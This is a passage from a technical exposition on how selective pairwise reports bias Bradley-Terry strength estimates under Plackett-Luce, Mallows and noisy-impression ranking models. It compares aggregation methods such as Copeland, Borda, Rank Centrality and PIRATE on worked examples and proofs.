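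Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia then proved in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (2014) that these are the only choices that work. An analyst who compares a place with any lower place must compare it with every lower place. The proof is by induction on the number of options, K. If one option is so strong that it almost always comes first, the others behave like a smaller problem on places 2 to K, so the rule must already hold there. Similarly, if one option is so weak that it almost always comes last, the rule must hold for places 1 to K − 1. Only the comparison between first and last place remains. If it did not fit the rule, subtracting the unbiased comparisons would leave first against last on its own, which is biased.

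That theorem covers choices in which each pair of places is either included or left out. Zhao and Xia extended it to arbitrary weights and to maximum likelihood, which is the version needed for coarsened data. A Bradley-Terry fit is consistent for the strengths if and only if λ(r,s) depends only on r. "Consistent" here means consistent for every possible set of strengths, because a fit can recover equal strengths even when λ doesn't meet this condition.

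Zhao and Xia also considered weights that depend on which options are compared, rather than on their places. Such weights leave an unbiased rule unbiased if each pair's weight is the same whichever option wins and the weighted pairs still connect all the options. In simulations with ten options, giving more weight to closely matched pairs made the estimates more accurate. But this kind of weighting cannot remove the bias from first-and-second data, because every pair there already fits the same wrong strengths exactly, whatever its weight. This helps to explain why Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues found no improvement in the rankings when they fitted the Bradley-Terry model to win rates instead of raw counts, so that rare pairs would count as much as common ones.

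Judges sometimes report more than a pair but less than a full ranking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an example with six options, a to f, in which 13 of the 15 pairwise orders are known. Treating all 13 as separate comparisons leads to errors that persist even with unlimited data. The analyst instead identifies *separators*, options for which the report settles exactly which others rank above and which rank below. Here the separators are a, in first place, and e, in fifth. The analyst keeps the comparisons between each separator and the options below it, five for a and one for e, and discards the other seven. One of those discarded is "b over e", which is true of the judge's ranking but would be selected because of the loser's place, whereas the rule allows selection only by the winner's place.

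Comparisons below the same separator need the same weight, but weights can differ between separators. Khetan and Oh choose the weights to make the estimates as accurate as possible. Their analysis assumes that the shape of the report is fixed before the judge fills in the options. This assumption plays the same role as rank-dependence for pairs.

### The rule depends on the shape of the noise

The Plackett-Luce model treats the two ends of a ranking differently because it fills the places from the top down. This is why second-and-third reports are unbiased in the table and first-and-second reports are not. If the model is described in terms of noisy impressions, the asymmetry comes from the skew of the Gumbel distribution.

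Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out the rule for other kinds of noise. If the Gumbel distribution is flipped, so that its long tail points the other way, the analyst must instead compare each place with all the places above it. If the noise is symmetric, as with the normal distribution, the analyst must use every pair of places. Zhao and Xia proved that the weights λ must all be equal for symmetric noise that meets some further conditions, which normal noise does.

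With three options and symmetric noise, a symmetry argument shows why comparing first place with the other two is biased. Reversing every ranking gives a model of the same kind, with the signs of the scores reversed. So if comparing first place with the other two were unbiased, comparing last place with the other two would be unbiased as well. Together, these two rules use first against second once, second against last once and first against last twice. Removing one full set of pairs, which is always unbiased, leaves only first against last, which would then have to be unbiased too. That comparison is biased, so the assumption is false.

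Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared a method that uses all pairs with one based on the top three places, in an experiment with five options, normal noise and up to 200 rankings. With 200 rankings, agreement with the true order was 0.29 higher for the all-pairs method, on a scale from −1 to 1. They attribute the difference to the top-three method's inconsistency, but that method also uses fewer comparisons, so the bias may not explain all of it.

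Rules such as "first place and a random other" are unbiased only if the Plackett-Luce model is right, and an analyst who has only pairs rarely knows the noise distribution. Drawing the two places uniformly at random is unbiased under all of these models.

### A perfect fit to the wrong strengths

Biased data can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the estimated strengths are right, although a poor fit is a reason to doubt them. The model predicts that the odds of A against B, multiplied by the odds of B against C, equal the odds of A against C. Reports of neighbouring places clearly fail this test, since 2.52 × 4.62 is 11.6 and the observed odds of A against C are 6.54. But first-and-second reports pass it (2.5 × 1.27 = 3.17), and so do first-and-last reports (7 × 6.33 = 44.3).

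Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues write that the first-and-second probabilities in this example are no longer coherent with a Plackett-Luce model. Those probabilities are incompatible with strengths of 14, 5 and 1, but the win rates within each pair fit strengths of 1/6, 1/15 and 1/19 exactly.

With more than three options, first-and-last reports generally stop fitting perfectly, but the misfit can be too small to notice. Take strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D. The probability that A comes first and B last is

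$$\frac{4}{10}\left(\frac{2}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\right)=0.060,$$

where the two terms in brackets are the two possible orders of C and D in the middle. The reverse has probability 0.031, so the observed odds are 1.91, compared with true odds of 1.33. In the same way, the odds are 2.18 for B against C and 4.15 for A against C. The first two multiply to 4.17, so the test misses by only 0.4%. Detecting this reliably from these three pairs would take more than three million reports of each. Meanwhile, the odds of A against C are more than twice their true value of 2.

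How often each pair appears is far more informative, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't test it. In first-and-second data, the three pairs make up 82%, 15% and 3% of the reports instead of a third each. Thirty reports would normally be enough to detect the difference.

The pattern can also suggest what kind of selection took place. In the example, the two strongest options dominate first-and-second data, the two weakest dominate second-and-third data, and the strongest and weakest together dominate first-and-last data. Equal shares are reassuring, because with these strengths no rank-dependent rule produces them except the one that draws all pairs of places evenly. (Selective data can still have equal shares by accident.)

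Unequal shares do not prove that the strengths are biased. Second-and-third reports have very unequal shares and no bias, and the same can be true of pairs fixed in advance. Unequal shares are weak evidence of bias unless the analyst has a reason to expect equal shares, such as documentation that the pairs were drawn at random.

When the process is known, we can sometimes use the counts to recover the strengths that the Bradley-Terry fit missed. If every judge ranks all the options and the first choice always appears in the report, an option wins one report for each judge who ranks it first. A then wins 70% of all reports, B 25% and C 5%, so their strengths are in the ratio 14 to 5 to 1. This works whether the first choice is paired with the second choice, the last choice or a random other option. If an organiser had instead drawn the pairs evenly in advance, the shares of wins would be 56%,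 37% and 8%, and we should trust the Bradley-Terry fit instead.

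## Checking whether the pairwise order survives

With strengths of 14, 5 and 1, the order A, B, C survived all six reporting rules. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues proved more generally that if the full rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model with distinct positive strengths, every rank-dependent process that reveals one pair per judge is *order-preserving*. This means that, for every pair, the observed odds favour the same option as the true odds. The analyst can rely on this without knowing λ.

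### A proof by swapping two options

Suppose i is stronger than j. Let π be any ranking with i in place r and j in a lower place s, and let π′ be the same ranking with i and j swapped. A rank-dependent process reveals places r and s with the same probability λ(r,s) in both rankings. Revealing them produces the report "i over j" under π and "j over i" under π′, so it is enough to show that π is more probable than π′.

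Under the Plackett-Luce model, both probabilities are fractions with the same numerator, the product of all the strengths. The denominator has one factor per place, which is the total strength of the options still waiting when that place comes up. Down to place r, both i and j are waiting in both rankings, and after place s neither is. The factors differ only at places r + 1 to s, where j is still waiting in π and i is still waiting in π′. If $T_t$ is the total strength of the other options waiting at place t, then

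$$\frac{P_\theta(\pi)}{P_\theta(\pi')}=\prod_{t=r+1}^{s}\frac{T_t+\theta_i}{T_t+\theta_j}.$$

Every factor is greater than 1 because i is stronger than j. Each ranking with i above j has exactly one partner with j above i, so summing over these pairs, weighted by λ, gives $q_{ij}>q_{ji}$.

With strengths 14, 5 and 1, swapping A and C turns the ranking A, B, C into C, B, A. The two factors are (5 + 14)/(5 + 1) and 14/1, so the first ranking is 44.3 times as likely as the second. This matches the earlier count of 665 judges with the first order and 15 with the second.

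The formula also limits the bias, because the observed odds are a weighted average of these ratios. When the revealed places are neighbours, there is only one factor, and it lies between 1 and $\theta_i/\theta_j$. Reports of neighbouring places can therefore shrink the gap between two options, but only reports of places further apart can exaggerate it.

If two strengths are equal, every ratio is 1 and the observed odds are even, as they should be. Strengths must be positive because an option with zero strength would come last in every ranking. First-and-second reports would then never include it, and its observed odds would be 0/0. With positive strengths, every ranking has some chance of occurring, so every pair eventually appears, with wins on both sides.

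The theorem is about probabilities, so a small sample can still show the wrong majority for a pair, or none. In the example, B and C make up 3% of the first-and-second reports, so a file of 30 reports has a 40% chance of containing no comparison between them. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues add that with enough reports, the probability that all the observed majorities are right at once gets arbitrarily close to 1.

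If every majority is right, the majorities can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A cycle that persists in a large dataset means that the rankings do not follow a Plackett-Luce model or that the coarsening is not rank-dependent. The absence of cycles is only weak evidence that the majorities are right, because wrong majorities can also form a consistent order.

### Which other ranking models have the property

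The proof needs only one fact about the Plackett-Luce model: putting the better of two options ahead makes a ranking more probable. A ranking model has *complete consensus*, the general version of this property, if there is a reference order such that, whenever i comes before j in that order, a ranking with i ahead of j is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. The reference order must also be strictly more probable than any ranking that differs from it by one swap. The term comes from *Probability models on rankings* (Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci, 1991). Statisticians had already studied the same kind of swap in a more general setting, in *Functions Decreasing in Transposition and Their Applications in Ranking Problems*.

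Marden (2017) states the condition more intuitively in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*. However the other options are placed, the better of i and j must be more likely to get the higher of the two remaining places. This rules out a population that prefers A to B 95% of the time when C is third but prefers B to A 55% of the time when C is first. That population could easily favour A overall, so a majority for A in the full rankings is a weaker property than complete consensus.

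Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues state the general result for any ranking model that satisfies the swap inequality. Their lemma as printed is slightly too strong, because it draws a strict conclusion from an inequality that allows ties. For example, if all rankings are equally probable, the inequality holds but every pair is tied. A strict majority requires at least one ranking that is strictly more probable than its partner and that has i and j in places the process can reveal. Migali and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all the inequalities are strict and that every ranking is possible. They also extend the argument to judges who reveal several comparisons at once.

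Many models based on noisy impressions have complete consensus. Suppose the noise has the same distribution, with density $f$, for every option, and that $i$ and $j$ have scores $u_i>u_j$. Let $x>y$ be the two impressions they make. The density is $f(x-u_i)f(y-u_j)$ if $i$ makes the higher impression and $f(x-u_j)f(y-u_i)$ if $j$ does. The first is at least as large as the second if a higher impression is always stronger evidence that it came from the better option, a condition called *monotone likelihood ratio*. This holds whatever impressions the other options make, so adding up all the cases gives complete consensus. Marden credits the result to Henery's 1981 work on horse races, as do Migali and colleagues. Normal and Gumbel noise meet the condition, but the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution does not. The argument also fails if the noise is wider for some options than for others, as it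 might be for an answer that people either love or hate.

The *Mallows model* has a reference order and a number φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where d is the ranking's distance from the reference order. This is usually the *Kendall distance*, the number of pairs on which the two orders disagree. Swapping i and j into the wrong order adds one disagreement for the pair itself and two for every option that lies between them in both orders. A ranking with i and j in the correct order is therefore at least 1/φ times as probable as the same ranking with them swapped. The observed odds are then also at least 1/φ under every rank-dependent rule, a lower bound that the Plackett-Luce model lacks.

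The answer varies for other distances, and the literature is unreliable on the details. Marden lists Hamming distance (the number of options in the wrong place) and Ulam distance (the number of single options that have to be moved to restore the order) as having complete consensus. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) lists Ulam distance and Cayley distance (the number of swaps needed). Small examples show that none of the three has it. If the reference order is A, B, C, the ranking C, B, A is one swap away. Exchanging A and B puts them in the right order but gives C, A, B, which is two swaps away. The Hamming distance also rises, from 2 to 3. For Ulam distance, an example with four options is enough. If the reference order is A, B, C, D, the ranking B, C, D, A is one move away. Exchanging A and C puts them in the right order but gives B, A, D, C, which is two moves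 away.

| Ranking model | Complete consensus |
|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, distinct strengths | Yes, always strict |
| Noisy impressions with identical normal or Gumbel noise, distinct scores | Yes, always strict |
| Mallows with Kendall distance | Yes, always strict |
| Mallows with footrule distance (total number of places by which options are displaced) | Yes, but some swaps leave the probability unchanged |
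| Mallows with Hamming or Cayley distance | No, fails with three options |
| Mallows with Ulam distance | No, fails with four options |

The footrule row shows that coarsening can hide an order that full rankings would reveal. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that majorities among full rankings recover the reference order under several distances, including the footrule. But C, A, B and C, B, A are both at footrule distance 4 from A, B, C, so they are equally likely. If judges report only their second and third places, A is compared with B only in these two rankings, and the pair is tied however many judges take part, even though full rankings from the same judges would show a majority for A.

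### Two orders, one set of data

Hamming distance causes a worse problem than ties. Suppose φ is 1/2, the reference order is A, B, C, and 16 judges match the model's probabilities exactly.

| Order | Options out of place | Judges | Report of second and third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8 | B over C |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 | C over B |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2 | A over C |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | B over A |
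| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | C over A |
| C, A, B | 3 | 1 | A over B |

Eleven of the 16 judges prefer A to B, but B wins two of the three reports that compare them. Both beat C, so the reports give the order B, A, C, with no cycle to alert the analyst that A and B are reversed.

An analyst who knew that the model used Hamming distance could correct for this reversal. Migali and colleagues found a case where even that knowledge does not help. Each judge reveals only their first choice. When the reference order is A, B, C, ten of the 16 judges name A, three name B and three name C. Changing the reference order to A, C, B swaps B and C throughout the table but leaves the totals at ten, three and three. The two orders produce identical data, so no method can tell them apart, however many judges there are.

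The same thing happens if each judge compares their first choice with another option picked at random. B and C are then interchangeable in the reports, so we cannot tell which is better, although the same rule gives unbiased strengths under the Plackett-Luce model.

Migali and colleagues prove a similar result for models in which some rankings never occur. In their example, every judge has the order A, B, C and again reveals only the first choice. A always wins, and the data would be the same if every judge had the order A, C, B. The judges' unanimity causes the problem, because first choices give information about the order of B and C only when some judge does not put A first. When complete consensus is strict, the analyst only has to check that the exact reverse of the reference order is possible. Migali and colleagues show that all other rankings are then possible too, because each correction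 of a wrongly ordered pair raises the probability and the reverse order is therefore the least probable ranking.

### Judges who disagree about the order

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give an example in which the pairwise order does not survive. Eighty percent of judges rank the options A, B, C, 10% rank them B, C, A and 10% rank them C, B, A. A is clearly the favourite in the full rankings, where 80% of judges prefer it to each of the other options and 90% prefer B to C.

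Suppose each judge reports only the order of their last two choices. The 80% who put A first report "B over C". The others report "C over A" or "B over A", so A loses every comparison in which it appears, and the order inferred from the reports is B, C, A. Other reporting rules can also distort the order.

| Places revealed | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, evenly at random | A wins 80% | A wins 80% | B wins 90% |
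| First and second | A wins 100% | Never appears | Tied |
| Second and third | B wins 100% | C wins 100% | B wins 100% |
| First and last | B wins 100% | A wins 89% | Never appears |

In this population, a large group likes A best and a small group likes A least. Second-and-third reports omit each judge's first choice, so the only reports that mention A come from its opponents, who rank it last. The same rule was harmless in the earlier example where 99% of judges ranked A first. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a judge who doesn't rank a strong option first almost always ranks it second, so even the few reports that mentioned A were favourable.

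Differences between groups do not upset the pairwise order as long as the groups share one reference order. If π is at least as probable as its partner π′ in every group, it is also at least as probable in the whole population, whatever the sizes of the groups. Proschan (1992), in *A partial ordering of rank densities*, uses this fact in geometric form, treating the ranking distributions with a swap property of this kind as a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members. One group might see large differences between the options and another only small ones, and the groups can even follow different rank-dependent rules, because each contributes at least as many reports of "i over j" as of "j over i". The mixture is generally no longer a Plackett-Luce model, so no single set of strengths describes it, but the order remains correct.

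When the groups have different reference orders, the guarantee fails even if each group follows a Plackett-Luce model perfectly. Suppose 80% of judges have strengths of 14, 5 and 1 for A, B and C, and 20% have strengths of 1, 5 and 14. Overall, 62% of judges prefer A to B. In second-and-third reports, A is compared with B only when C comes first, which happens in 5% of the majority's rankings and 70% of the minority's. The minority therefore supplies 78% of the comparisons between A and B, and B wins 71% of the comparisons from both groups combined. The reports would favour A only if the minority made up less than about 5% of judges.

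The rule that reveals the first-placed option and a random other option has a different weakness, because it penalises compromise options. If the two groups are equally large, 55% of judges rank B above A in the full rankings, and 55% rank B above C. But only 25% rank B first, while 37.5% rank A first and 37.5% rank C first. B therefore wins only 40% of its reported comparisons with either rival and comes last.

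This matters for anyone who uses Zephyr-style pairs to rank the language models that wrote the responses. Different kinds of prompt may then play the role of the disagreeing judges. If one model is best at code and worst at poetry, and another is the reverse, a model that reliably comes second at both could lose to each of them in the reported pairs, even if it beats each of them on most prompts.

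If the analyst assumes nothing about the rankings, the only safe rank-dependent rule is to draw the two places uniformly at random. Suppose a process reveals one pair of places more often than another. Slightly under half of the judges put A and B in the pair revealed more often, with A above B, and the rest put them in the other pair, with B above A. The true majority favours B, but if the split is close enough, the observed majority favours A. Such a population exists for every uneven λ.

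Single comparisons do not show whether the population is of this kind. Full rankings from even a small sample of judges would help, because they would show whether judges who do not rank an option first tend to rank it second or last.

### A correct order by a thin margin

Even when the order survives, the evidence for it may be weak. The *margin* between two options is the difference between the shares of their comparisons that each wins. For example, if one option has strength 2 and nine others have strength 1, the strong option should beat any given rival two times out of three, a margin of 0.333. If judges report only their first and second places, the observed odds fall to 10/9 and the margin to 0.053.

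The number of comparisons needed to establish a majority grows with the inverse square of the margin. If two options are compared n times independently and the true margin is m, the weaker one wins at least half the time with probability at most $e^{-nm^2/2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 83 comparisons when the margin is 0.333 and about 3,300 when it is 0.053.

How often the pair appears also matters. Migali and colleagues define the *identification rate* as the pair's share of the reports multiplied by the square of its margin. In the ten-option example, 3.8% of first-and-second reports include the strong option and a given rival, compared with 2.2% if all pairs were equally likely. This higher frequency makes up for part of the loss, so the analyst needs about 23 times as many judges to determine that pair's order, rather than 40.

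If A, B and C have strengths of 14, 5 and 1, the same calculation gives the approximate number of reports needed to reduce the risk of a wrong majority to 1%. To recover the order A, B, C, the majority must be right both for A against B and for B against C.

| Places revealed | Reports needed for A against B | Reports needed for B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Any two, evenly at random | 123 | 62 |
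| First and second | 61 | 22,300 |
| Second and third | 821 | 30 |
| First and last | 123 | 64 |
| First and a random other | 86 | 138 |
| Two neighbouring places, evenly at random | 114 | 61 |

A rule that is bad for estimating strengths can still be good for finding the order. First-and-last reports exaggerate the odds of A against C threefold, but they reveal the order as quickly as an even draw does. Second-and-third reports give unbiased strengths but need almost seven times as many judges, because A is rarely among the last two. First-and-second reports work very well for finding the winner but very poorly for ranking B and C, because those two seldom appear together and the margin is only 0.12 when they do.

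Simulations by Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues are consistent with this. They used Plackett-Luce rankings of three to seven options, with a fixed pair of places. The order was harder to learn when the two places were closer together, and hardest when they were neighbours. This problem does not arise in the last row of the table, because the neighbouring places there vary from judge to judge.

Some disagreement among judges can speed up identification of the correct order. Migali and colleagues examine first-and-second reports under the Mallows model with Kendall distance and three options. As φ approaches 0, all judges rank the options A, B, C, so their reports never compare B with C. As φ approaches 1, the rankings become random and the margins vanish. The identification rate for B against C, the harder of the two neighbouring pairs, is highest when φ is about 0.35, where only half of the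 judges hold exactly the order A, B, C.

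## Choosing a method to turn the comparisons into a ranking

Even when coarsening doesn't change the winner of any pair, the analyst has to combine the pairs into one ranking. Some methods use only the winner of each pair, while others also use the size of the win, which coarsening can still distort.

### The methods, on one set of reports

If the 1,140 judges from the earlier example, whose rankings match strengths of 14, 5 and 1 for A, B and C, report only their first and second choices, A beats B by 665 reports to 266. A beats C by 133 to 42, and B beats C by only 19 to 15.

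*Copeland's method* gives an option one point for each rival it beats in a majority of their comparisons, then sorts the options by points. A gets two points, B one and C none.

The *feedback arc set* method picks the order that contradicts the fewest reports. The order A, B, C contradicts 266 + 42 + 15 = 323 of them. A, C, B contradicts 327, and every other order contradicts more. The name comes from drawing each report as an arrow from winner to loser, then removing as few arrows as possible to eliminate all cycles. The analyst can also add up win rates instead of reports, or count contradicted majorities.

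*Borda's method* has two versions, both called "Borda count". One adds up an option's win rates against each rival, so A scores 665/931 + 133/175 = 1.47. The other divides the option's total wins by its total comparisons, so A scores 798/1,106, or 72%. The two can produce different rankings when some options face easier opponents than others.

*Rank Centrality* ranks options by the share of time a random walk spends on each. At each step, the walk picks another option at random and moves there with a probability equal to that option's win rate against the current one, so it spends more time on options that win more. If the win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, these shares are proportional to the options' strengths.

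Finally, an analyst can fit the Bradley-Terry model, ignore the sizes of the estimated strengths and keep only their order.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, points | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda, sum of win rates | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Borda, overall win rate | 72% | 30% | 27% |
| Rank Centrality, share of time | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength | 3.17 | 1.27 | 1 |

All of them give the right order here.

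### What the proofs cover

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues proved that Copeland's method and all three versions of feedback arc set are consistent for the order if full rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model with distinct strengths and each judge reveals one pair, chosen by a rule based on the items' ranks. With enough reports, every observed majority is right, so these methods recover the true order.

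When the majority is right for every pair, the best of K options beats K − 1 others, the next beats K − 2, and so on down to zero, so sorting by Copeland points gives the true order. For feedback arc set, any order other than the true one has two neighbouring options the wrong way round. Swapping them changes no other pair and reduces the number of contradicted reports, because the majority for that pair is right. Every wrong order can therefore be improved, so only the true order minimises the number of contradicted reports.

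Neither argument uses the Plackett-Luce model beyond the correct majorities, so both also work for any other ranking model whose majorities survive the coarsening.

Feedback arc set can be slow to compute, because fifteen options have 1.3 trillion possible orders and no known algorithm is fast in every case. If all the majorities agree with one order, that order is the answer and no search is needed, but small samples often contain cycles. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, study a method that for single comparisons amounts to feedback arc set on raw counts, and they compute it with an approximate algorithm. They prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs tends to zero as long as every rater is more likely to favour the better option of each pair. This holds even if raters' preferences differ greatly in strength and some options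 appear more often than others. Their analysis treats the options shown to each rater as given, so it does not cover selection by rank.

Bradley-Terry is harder to analyse because the estimate for one pair depends on all the others. But it recovers the order if the process reveals any pair of places at least as often as each pair nested inside it. For example, this requires λ(1,4) to be at least as large as λ(1,3), λ(2,3) and λ(2,4). The proof again swaps two options, once in the estimates and once in the rankings.

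Suppose option i is truly stronger than j, but the fit gives i a strength u that is smaller than the strength v it gives j. Exchange the two values and leave every other option's strength, $t_k$, alone. The average log-likelihood per report then changes by

$$(q_{ij}-q_{ji})\log\frac{v}{u}+\sum_{k}\left[(q_{ik}-q_{jk})\log\frac{v(u+t_k)}{u(v+t_k)}+(q_{kj}-q_{ki})\log\frac{v+t_k}{u+t_k}\right].$$

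All three logarithms are positive because v is larger than u, so the change improves the fit if i beats j more often than j beats i, i beats every third option k at least as often as j does, and k beats j at least as often as k beats i. These are frequencies among all reports, not win rates. Under these conditions, the original fit can't have been the best one. The best fit can't give i and j equal strengths either, because i would then have more wins and fewer losses than j against the same estimated opponents.

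The nesting condition guarantees the two facts about k. Take a ranking π with i in place r, j in a lower place s and k in place t, and let π′ be the same ranking with i and j swapped. Adding up over all such rankings gives

$$q_{ik}-q_{jk}=\sum_{\pi}\bigl(P(\pi)-P(\pi')\bigr)\bigl(\lambda(r,t)-\lambda(s,t)\bigr),$$

where λ counts as zero if k stands ahead of the other option. The first bracket is positive under the Plackett-Luce model. The second can't be negative, because when k comes after both, places s to t lie inside places r to t. The argument for $q_{kj}-q_{ki}$ is the same. Since the proof needs only that π is more probable than π′, it also covers the Mallows model with Kendall distance.

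The nesting condition holds when the two revealed places are drawn uniformly at random, when they are first and last, and when they are first and a random other place. It fails when they are first and second, because λ(1,2) is 1 and λ(1,3) is 0. Bradley-Terry still gets the order right in that case under the Plackett-Luce model, because its strengths converge to $1/(S-\theta_i)$, which rises with $\theta_i$. The condition is therefore sufficient for a correct order but not necessary.

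### Why the ranking model affects which method does best

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues also compared the methods in their simulations with three to seven options and a fixed pair of places. For every possible pair of places, they counted how many pairs of options each method put in the wrong order and averaged the counts over 500 runs per setting. Besides the methods described here, they tested a least-squares fit to the log odds, other random walks and several techniques for combining the outputs of classifiers.

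With Plackett-Luce rankings, all the methods did fairly well. Bradley-Terry was slightly better than the rest, and feedback arc set was visibly worse, especially as the number of options grew. With Mallows rankings, Bradley-Terry did worse and Copeland did much better than all the other methods. Feedback arc set also did significantly better when it used only the majorities. The researchers suggest that the Mallows model favours methods that use only wins and losses because it is based on order rather than scores.

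In the Plackett-Luce example, only 34 of the 1,140 reports compare B with C. If another 1,140 judges from the same population reported their top two, there would be a 22% chance of a majority for C over B and a 5% chance of a tie. Copeland uses no other data to compare this pair. Bradley-Terry also uses the 931 comparisons of A with B and the 175 of A with C, which show that B does better than C against A. This indirect evidence cuts the chance of reversing B and C to about 8%. Copeland would need roughly four times as many judges to do as well.

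Now suppose the rankings follow a Mallows model with φ = 1/2 and the judges again report their top two. Out of every 21 reports, A beats B by 8 to 4, A beats C by 4 to 2 and B beats C by 2 to 1, so the odds are 2 to 1 for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit these odds, because if A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 2 to 1, A's odds against C must be 4 to 1. The fitted strengths are 1, 0.55 and 0.41, which give the right order, but B's estimated odds against C are only 1.36 to 1. The indirect evidence is now misleading, so Bradley-Terry needs about 2.4 times as many reports as Copeland to have the same chance of reversing B and C.

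Majority-based methods also have theoretical support under the Mallows model. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that if a method always returns the majority order when one exists, as Copeland's does, the number of full rankings it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of options.

The 2017 study also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. The true order of the sushi is unknown, so each method was scored against the ranking it produced from all the pairs. Over 100 repetitions, the methods performed about equally well, and all did better when the two places were drawn at random than when they were fixed. This test measures how much coarsening changes each method's ranking. It can't show which method is right, because a method that made the same mistake on full and coarsened data would get a perfect score.

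Based on these results, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues expected most of the methods, including Bradley-Terry, to recover the correct order under rank-dependent coarsening given enough data, but they proved this only for Copeland and feedback arc set.

### Two ways for scores to mislead

A counterexample by Migali and colleagues shows that the overall win rate, the second version of Borda, is not consistent even under the Plackett-Luce model. Each judge ranks four options and reveals two comparisons, first place against second and third against fourth. Every option therefore appears in exactly one comparison per judge, and wins it if the judge ranks it first or third.

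If A, B, C and D have strengths of 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01, A and B fill the top two places in 73% of rankings. In those rankings, C beats D for third place nine times out of ten. Overall, C has a 0.66 probability of coming third but only a 0.09 probability of coming first.

| Option | First place | Third place | Overall win rate | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 2.14 |
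| B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2.04 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.61 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

C has the best overall win rate, although it is only third strongest and less than a fifth as strong as A, because it is compared mostly with D, the weakest. In the extreme version that Migali and colleagues analyse, A's win rate tends to 1/2 and C's to 1. Adding up the win rates against each rival gives the right order here, because C's many wins over D then count as wins against a single opponent. A Bradley-Terry fit to these reports also gives the right order.

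But both of those methods can fail when the size of the wins is misleading, which can happen when judges report both ends of their rankings. In an invented example, A beats B by 455 reports to 445 and C by 52 to 48, while B beats C by 690 to 210. When there are many good options, the comparisons at the top are nearly even. A rarely appears anywhere else, so even its comparisons with C are close. B sometimes falls to the bottom, where it beats C clearly.

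| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, points | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Borda, sum of win rates | 1.03 | 1.26 | 0.71 | B, A, C |
| Borda, overall win rate | 51% | 63% | 26% | B, A, C |
| Rank Centrality, share of time | 34% | 45% | 21% | B, A, C |
| Bradley-Terry, score | −0.07 | 0 | −1.06 | B, A, C |

The majority for every pair supports the order A, B, C. Copeland returns this order. Feedback arc set does too, because the order contradicts 703 reports, compared with 713 for B, A, C. The other four methods put B first.

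Bradley-Terry ranks B above A because A's poor record against C outweighs its ten-report lead over B. Suppose the model gave A and B equal strengths. C loses 742 of its 1,000 comparisons, so the model would predict that A wins half of its 900 comparisons with B and about 74 of its 100 with C, or 524 in total. A actually wins only 507. The model would also predict 1,118 wins for B, which actually wins 1,135. The fit therefore lowers A's strength and raises B's.

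Such failures can also occur without coarsening. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) showed that the family of models that includes Bradley-Terry does not always follow the majority when fitted by maximum likelihood. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) lists agreement with pairwise majorities among the properties that reward modelling lacks. Coarsening makes the problem more likely because it can produce win rates that no set of strengths fits, even when the full rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

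A popular shortcut is to rank options by their win rates against one benchmark. Migali and colleagues show that this can fail under the Babington-Smith model, in which a judge compares every pair separately and the results count as a ranking only if they contain no cycle. In their example, A beats B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.7. If judges report only their first and second choices, the win rates match these probabilities exactly. With A as the benchmark, C wins 40% of the time and B only 30%, so C ranks above B, although B wins 70% of its comparisons with C. Full rankings would avoid this mistake, because 33% of them put B above A and only 27% put C above A.

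Migali and colleagues argue that the same pattern makes Rank Centrality fail if A is strong enough, but their argument does not work for three options. With their numbers, the walker spends 48% of the time on A, 30% on B and 22% on C, which is the right order. Rank Centrality would reverse B and C only if C's win rate against A, divided by B's win rate against A, exceeded B's odds of beating C. That cannot happen in this model under complete consensus. Their simulations are better evidence against Rank Centrality.

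### Fifteen options, reported from both ends

In the simulation with 15 options, Migali and colleagues generated judges' rankings from a Plackett-Luce model with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each judge revealed the order of their top three and of their bottom three, which gave six comparisons. Over five runs with up to ten million judges, their own algorithm, PIRATE, reached the true order, but Bradley-Terry, the overall win rate and Rank Centrality did not. When they used ten options and drew each pair at random in advance, all four methods did about equally well.

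This is strong evidence against the expectation from 2017. It applies to the earlier setting even though each judge gives six comparisons, because an analyst could keep only one of the six, chosen at random. That would be an ordinary rank-dependent process with λ = 1/6 for each of the six pairs of places. The expected win rates and each pair of options' share of the comparisons would stay the same, so the methods would settle on the same wrong order. The earlier simulations had at most seven options and always revealed a single fixed pair of places, so they never mixed reports from the top with reports from the bottom.

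The mixture probably causes the failure. Reports from the top three places shrink the gaps between options, while reports from the bottom three give the true odds, so the distortion of a pair depends on how often its two options appear together in the top three and in the bottom three. The process also breaks the nesting condition, because it reveals the comparison between first and third place but never the one between first and fourth.

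PIRATE avoids this by using only majorities. It works as follows:

1. For each pair, compute the share of comparisons that each option won.
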